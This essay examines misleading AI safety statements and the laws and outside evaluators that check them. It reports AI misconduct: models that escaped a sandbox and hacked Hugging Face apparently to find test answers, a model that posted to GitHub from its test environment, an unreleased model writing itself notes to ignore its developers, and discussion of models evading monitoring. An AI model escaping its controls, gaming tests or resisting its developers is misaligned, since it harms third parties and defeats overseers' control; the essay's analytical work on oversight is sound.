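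The entry on Fable 5's hidden limits is less helpful. Anthropic listed the sections it had changed and linked to its public statement on the reversal, but did not say in the log that the original limits were invisible to users. The rewritten section describes only the new arrangement and omits the earlier 0.03% estimate. In a later section, Anthropic wrote that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude’s capabilities", which few readers would recognise as a description of secretly weakened answers. Anthropic printed the old and new figures for a change of a tenth of a percentage point, but did not reproduce the old wording of the most disputed paragraph in the card. Readers now have to follow a link or find a copy on a critic's website to see it.

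The launch post's list of new safeguards still leaves out AI development, although Anthropic has since added a dated note to the post crediting the company that developed some of the material in a biology test. In the executive summary and introduction of its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again used biology and cybersecurity as its examples, and the introduction has no section like the one that disclosed the limit in June. If the limit is visible, these omissions matter less than they did at first, because a user who runs into the limit will see a message.

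For just over two weeks, until a correction on 25 June, the executive summary described the risk from Fable 5's alignment as "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". In its next card, in September, Anthropic wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who had read only the original June summary would have seen "low" both times and missed that Anthropic had become more worried.

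## When a misleading safety statement breaks a rule

Public pressure made Anthropic drop the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 within two days, but it gave nobody a right to see the company's drafts. A state attorney general can subpoena internal messages, which may show whether a company knew its statement would mislead. The attorney general can also ask a court for a penalty.

No official could enforce the voluntary promises that developers made at the White House and in Seoul. California made some similar duties binding with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

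### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

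The ban covers "false or misleading" statements, so a company can break it with an accurate sentence that misleads. "Materially" roughly corresponds to the fourth premise, that the inference matters to a decision. But the ban's subject matter is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

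Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 4 ranking would therefore both fall outside the ban. OpenAI's claim in 2024 that o1-preview could not help non-experts create biological threats is much closer to what the law covers. The wording does not limit the ban to reassuring statements, so a developer that exaggerated a catastrophic danger could break it too.

The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless claim does not qualify. Anthropic inaccurately reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold. That statement would have a good chance of qualifying, since Anthropic itself gave METR the material that revealed the mistake.

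Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception to answer the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given outsiders a regular way to check what companies say.

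SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card counts as such a report, but one published six weeks after release, as Grok 4's was, would miss the deadline. Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but the law does not specify where in the report an unwelcome result should go. If they remove sensitive material, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

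### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations.

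Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Customers may therefore still depend on the launch post even when the regulator is well informed.

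| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
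| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European fines can also apply to a company that gives the Commission misleading information in response to a request. This protects the regulator, but it doesn't directly protect people who read a misleading chart on a company's website.

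### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule that out because the model had passed all three tests OpenAI used as warning signs.

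Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the High cybersecurity rating triggered safeguards OpenAI had not applied. The disputed clause, in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for models with that rating to have High-standard safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to contain a model that pursues goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research while OpenAI's staff are using the model.

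With the steps written out, the case against OpenAI runs as follows.

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework.
2. The framework requires misalignment safeguards whenever a model rated High for cybersecurity goes into large-scale internal use.
3. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
4. OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale.
5. It had not put the required safeguards in place.

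OpenAI's own card supports much of this. The company wrote that it had a large-scale system monitoring all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but that this system reviewed behaviour only after the fact and so did not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal use. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on rejecting the second step.

1. The column beside the clause describes the danger, which is that a model might get round OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring.
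2. According to that column, the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction.
3. The safeguards are therefore necessary only for a model that has both abilities.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy.

OpenAI gave this reading in a note in the card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

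The argument from purpose has some force, since a safeguard may be unnecessary when the danger it guards against can't arise. But the clause contains no such condition, and a company can sensibly require protection before it is sure that a model needs it. OpenAI had also put long-range autonomy among its "research categories", some of which it could not yet measure rigorously, and an ability that nobody can measure well is a poor basis for deciding when a safeguard applies.

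Another table in the framework is less clear. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report on any model rated High in any tracked category. Taken literally, this would cover GPT-5.3-Codex, as well as earlier models that OpenAI had treated as High only for biology. But because the row is about long-range autonomy, it could also be read as applying only to models that have it, which would support OpenAI's position.

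Before the dispute began, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarized the clause as meaning that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This is useful evidence that a careful reader understood the text this way but was unsure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the clause was unambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so Calvin had an interest in seeing the law applied strictly.

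OpenAI's last step is also open to question. The company had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that this could not prove the model lacked the ability, especially as an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government tester found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.

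The model's improvement does not show that it reached the threshold. It failed the hardest simulations and solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks. The more telling problem is that OpenAI used two standards of proof in one document. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy.

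The Midas Project has the better reading of the clause, though a court might accept OpenAI's. If a court did find a breach, OpenAI might be liable even if it acted in good faith. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation with no such exception. The exception could therefore excuse OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not the missing safeguards.

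OpenAI conceded that its old wording "could give the impression" that a High cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards, which is unusual in a dispute over misleading presentation. It could have prevented that impression by revising the sentence before launch. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

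The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The enforcement it has since announced began with a different event, the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the law's test of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a company has two frameworks, readers need to know which promises it considers legally binding.

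### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI faced a similar complaint before the law took effect. It published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the policy's terms, The Information reported, citing company documents. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly".

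In September 2025 that broke a promise but carried no legal penalty. California's attorney general could now treat the same conduct as a violation, but only if the law covered the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training of an existing model. A company might argue that a small, fast coding model used less. That would resemble OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, except that SB 53 defines this vague term with a number.

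### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. KQED reports in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

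SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which sounds as if it should include this. But the law defines the term in four ways:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured as a result.
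- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was reported hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The definition that requires no injury concerns deception of the developer. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and had not asked the models to leave the test environment. KQED therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The company could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

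The gap was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one change made to answer opponents limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. He also told KQED that the law was still strong.

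Even a reportable incident might not have become public. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it voluntarily, which counts in its favour.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The proposed definition of this conduct fits the July attack well. It would probably miss another escape that OpenAI disclosed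 that month, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, unless the model had also threatened somebody else's data.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the request but found the company's account of its past support "a little funny". Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, but that such protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

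### Older laws and half-truths

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that it might have broken existing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They demanded that it preserve its records and stop running that kind of hacking test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

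In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of both deceptive safety claims and dangerous conduct. The court has not yet ruled on either accusation. The February complaint similarly concerned how well OpenAI controlled powerful models before or outside their public release.

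American consumer law has long treated some accurate statements as deceptive. Under the Federal Trade Commission's standard, a company deceives customers if a statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and would matter to their choices. The commission does not have to prove intent. This standard is close to the argument in the five premises, and it applies to ordinary product claims as well as catastrophic risks.

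Courts usually excuse vague boasts as "puffery", on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on them. OpenAI might therefore defend "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" more easily in court than a precise figure, even though the figure had much better evidence.

Securities law similarly protects investors. Federal Rule 10b-5 forbids a company to leave out an important fact if its other statements would mislead without it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone does not break this part of the rule, but a half-truth can. The Court's example of a half-truth was a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert.

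By that logic, a developer that publishes no safety results has stayed silent, while one that advertises a model's good result on a hacking test and leaves out a bad one may have told a half-truth. Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them and that they lost money as a result. Investors generally don't have to prove intent when they sue a company over a misleading registration document for new shares sold to the public.

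These rules matter more now that AI developers file with securities regulators, as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have done for years. After Google found a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. An AI developer would face the same problem if it warned investors that a model could escape from a test environment when one already had.

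## Outside checks on what developers publish

A lawsuit can take years, but a customer may have to choose a model in the week it launches. Researchers and non-profits have set up quicker checks. Some score developers on what they disclose or how safely they work, others write standards for reporting tests, and a few now send their own staff into the companies.

### How xAI can score 80% and an F

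Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company 0 or 1 on each of 100 questions. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI got 0 on a question about its largest public sources of training data because it had not disclosed them. It got 1 on the next question for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. In the December 2025 edition of the index, companies averaged about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI scored 14.

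Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the scoring of model documentation. Their software searches the web for a model's documentation, including cards, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the information on each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the software uses the majority label. The table of weights has 36 items in eight sections, although the number of items given in the paper's text is 23. Safety tests account for 25% of the score and critical risks, such as help with weapons, for another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI and Anthropic each scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

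The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement to grade nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas, each choosing how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F.

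| | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | December 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| What earns marks | 100 disclosures, one point each | Documentation on 36 weighted items | Safety practice, under 37 indicators |
| Who decides | Stanford researchers | Three language models | Seven experts |
| xAI's result | 14 out of 100 | About 80% | F (0.65, where an A is 4.0) |

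The Atlas and the Safety Index can both be right about xAI, because the Atlas scores disclosure and the Safety Index reviewers looked at what xAI had done. A disclosure score should reward a company for publishing a bad result. xAI published Grok 4's poor result on an honesty test, which gave readers specific information about deception, a topic worth up to 4 points in the Atlas however badly the model behaves. The card came out six weeks late, but the Atlas has no item for lateness. The Safety Index reviewers found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

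The Stanford result complicates this explanation, because Stanford also measures disclosure and put xAI near the bottom. The two scores differ partly in the questions they use. Stanford asks at length about a company's data, computing and business practices, whereas the Atlas gives almost half its marks to safety tests and risks, which xAI's short cards do cover. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on the questions, and a buyer who sees only the total score can't tell which questions it was based on.

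Expert judgement has its own weaknesses. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the seven reviewers disagreed. Companies score higher on one indicator if they answer the institute's survey, which xAI did not do. One reviewer founded Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. These weaknesses don't make xAI's F unreasonable, because the stated reasons are specific and xAI could rebut them by publishing the missing tests and procedures.

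These scores are good at exposing missing information but much worse at catching accurate statements that mislead, because none of them systematically compares a launch post with the card behind it. Meta could have published complete documentation for Llama 4 Maverick and still advertised the ranking of a different version. The Future of Life Institute does criticise leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for reassuring messages that don't match their companies' conduct, but it is judging their general behaviour. In its own introduction, the institute states as fact that Claude Mythos Preview identified "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws unknown to the software's makers), citing an April post by Anthropic in which that number was only a projection.

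### Standards for reporting a test

A reporting standard is narrower and lists what a developer should publish alongside each result. STREAM, a 2025 standard that McCaslin and Righetti helped to write, covers tests of chemical and biological danger. It asks developers to identify the exact version they tested and the safeguards that were active. They should also give a human score for comparison, or explain why they have none, and say what result would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1-preview would probably not have met the last two requirements, since it left out the experts' scores and did not say what score would have counted as dangerous.

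Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, cover AI tests of every kind. They reviewed 52 papers on good practice and interviewed 12 people who run or use such tests, then built a website that gathers published results and attaches four signals to them:

- Reproducibility shows whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt and the maximum length of an answer.
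- Completeness shows how much of the expected documentation exists.
- Provenance shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result.
- Comparability shows whether two scores came from the same setup, and whether different organisations got similar scores.

The site covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in just over half of cases.

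A score can be correct even if its settings aren't reported, and two honest testers can get different results from the same model. But the comparability signal is well suited to charts like the one Google published for Gemini Ultra in 2023, where it would have flagged that the two models' scores came from different methods.

The standard is less certain to reveal that a developer has switched model versions. Reuel and colleagues built a layer that matches different names for the same model, so that the model's results appear under one entry. But OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models, and the software can separate them only if somebody records that they differ.

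#### The four signals applied to Astra's 0%

A good test case is the claim in OpenAI's September 2026 card that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted system. The table shows the four signals for this claim, filled in by hand.

| Signal | What it adds to the 0% |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | OpenAI says how much effort the model used and that production safeguards were off. A full entry would also need the prompt and the other settings. |
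| Completeness | OpenAI explains where the tasks came from and warns that the result may not hold for other boundaries. |
| Provenance | OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the score. |
| Comparability | OpenAI compares Astra only with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate is 48% in the launch post and 55.4% at maximum effort in the card. |

A buyer would learn from this that the 0% is one company's measurement of its own models, which would be useful to know when reading a slogan about "the world's most aligned model". However, the four signals would probably miss the most important caveat, the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in a different simulation. The institute's test is not a version of OpenAI's, so the software has no basis for linking the two results, and a person who understands both tests has to do it.

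Neither standard can reveal a test that a developer ran and never mentioned, because STREAM applies only to tests a developer reports and Evaluation Cards collects only published results. Medical researchers usually address this problem with preregistration, announcing a trial before they know its result so that others notice if the result never appears. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework but leave it to other systems, because little of that information appears in published reports. Without preregistration, a company can still test many versions privately, as Meta did before launching Llama 4.

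### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside a company can see the tests it never published. Until recently, outside testers mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and nobody can judge those procedures by testing the finished model.

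In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like" access. Anthropic followed with *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| Agreement | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six staff, with internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them. |
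| OpenAI with METR | Saved versions, training and test runs, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information. |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
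| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some unpublished alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings. |

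Anthropic's terms for METR are the broadest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic has also given up its power to block publication, which it held when METR reviewed the survey of 16 employees earlier in the year. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

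OpenAI's terms vary more, and they are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

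OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise. A reader who remembered that promise could easily have taken the announcement to mean that OpenAI had kept it.

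#### Redactions and delays

Even a company with good reasons for secrecy could use its right to redact to hide the evidence for an awkward finding, leaving readers with a weaker report. Most of these agreements include a partial remedy. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in November (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), it had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Transluce and Apollo Research can also explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

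Beyond redaction, OpenAI bars Apollo Research from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects staff and the company from having a misunderstood remark published, but it also lets OpenAI delay an accurate but embarrassing account.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is more serious. If Transluce found an internal model writing itself notes to ignore its developers, as an unreleased Astra model had done, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

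OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication so that it has time to fix problems first. This is one of its September principles for outside assessors, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible when a report describes a hole in the company's monitoring, just as security researchers wait before publishing a software flaw. It makes less sense when a report finds that a sentence in a launch post misleads customers, because the company can fix the sentence in minutes and people are relying on it in the meantime.

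Outside review is slow even without a formal delay. METR published its review on 5 November, about three months after Anthropic's report and nearly four months after the 15 July date of the models it covered. Transluce's staff start in early December, three months after OpenAI called Astra the world's most aligned model. They will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may be able to say how far tests of that kind can support such a claim. Any findings would come long after most customers had read OpenAI's claim.

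#### Are the evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any power METR has over it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

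METR has published two findings that an evaluator merely protecting its friends would have had little reason to release. In May it identified an inaccurate sentence in Anthropic's risk report. In its November review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But good conduct so far doesn't settle what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that could stop a profitable launch. Gyges is right that only a law or a binding contract could guarantee METR's access in that case.

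Money raises a similar problem. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and acknowledged when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Goodfire's position is the least clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's project looked much like contract work.

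The other large developers have done less of this in public. Google and Meta, but not xAI, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 to examine the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

Evaluators inside a company can catch problems that scores and standards don't reveal, such as an unreported test, a result from the wrong version, or a summary that doesn't match the underlying answers. But the published terms cover risk reports, training and monitoring, not review of the launch post. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a design that could close this gap, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one. The developer could include the safety claims from its draft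 announcement.

### Does criticism punish the developers who disclose most?

Much of the evidence against Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their own documents, and critics have little to quote from a company that doesn't publish much. Some people conclude from this that criticism does more harm than good.

1. A developer that discloses more gives critics more to find fault with.
2. Critics therefore treat it more harshly than a developer that discloses little.
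3. This treatment costs the developer something it cares about, such as customers or reputation.
4. Developers respond by disclosing less.
5. The public loses more from this than it gains from the corrections that critics obtain.

Counting the bad results that developers publish can make the more open developer look worse. Suppose two developers each have 20 embarrassing test results, and one publishes 15 of them while the other publishes five. A journalist who counts bad results will find three times as many at the more open company. Developers also choose which tests to run, and Campsie and colleagues found that their choices often differ. A developer that never tests its model for deception has no deception rate to report, so it can look better than a rival that ran the test and published a poor score.

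It is less clear whether critics treat open companies more harshly. They strongly criticized Anthropic for the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, which it had disclosed in its own card. But they were at least as hard on Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card and on xAI for doing the same with Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its best grade for sharing information, a B+, and gave xAI a D. Such grades partly correct the bias in news coverage because they also count what a company has left out.

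There is little evidence that criticism makes developers disclose less. Google was criticised for missing and meagre reports in 2025, and then published a card and a separate safety report in the month it released Gemini 3 Pro. After the protests over Fable 5, Anthropic still published more than 200 pages on its next model, and it now keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its models find. OpenAI published six cases of its models misbehaving less than two weeks after critics attacked its "most aligned" slogan. Outsiders can't see what companies leave out, though, so criticism may still discourage some disclosure. New laws limit the damage if it does, because they require large developers to publish some of this information.

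The benefits of outside checks are easier to document. Anthropic made its hidden limits visible, and LMArena closed the loophole that Meta had used. Nobody has yet shown that companies have withheld something more valuable than these corrections, as the objection would require.

The objection applies to critics who take the worst number from a long card and present it as a scandal, without asking whether rivals ran the same test. But critics of launch posts mostly ask a company for more information, such as the matching GPT-4 score that Google left out of its Gemini table.
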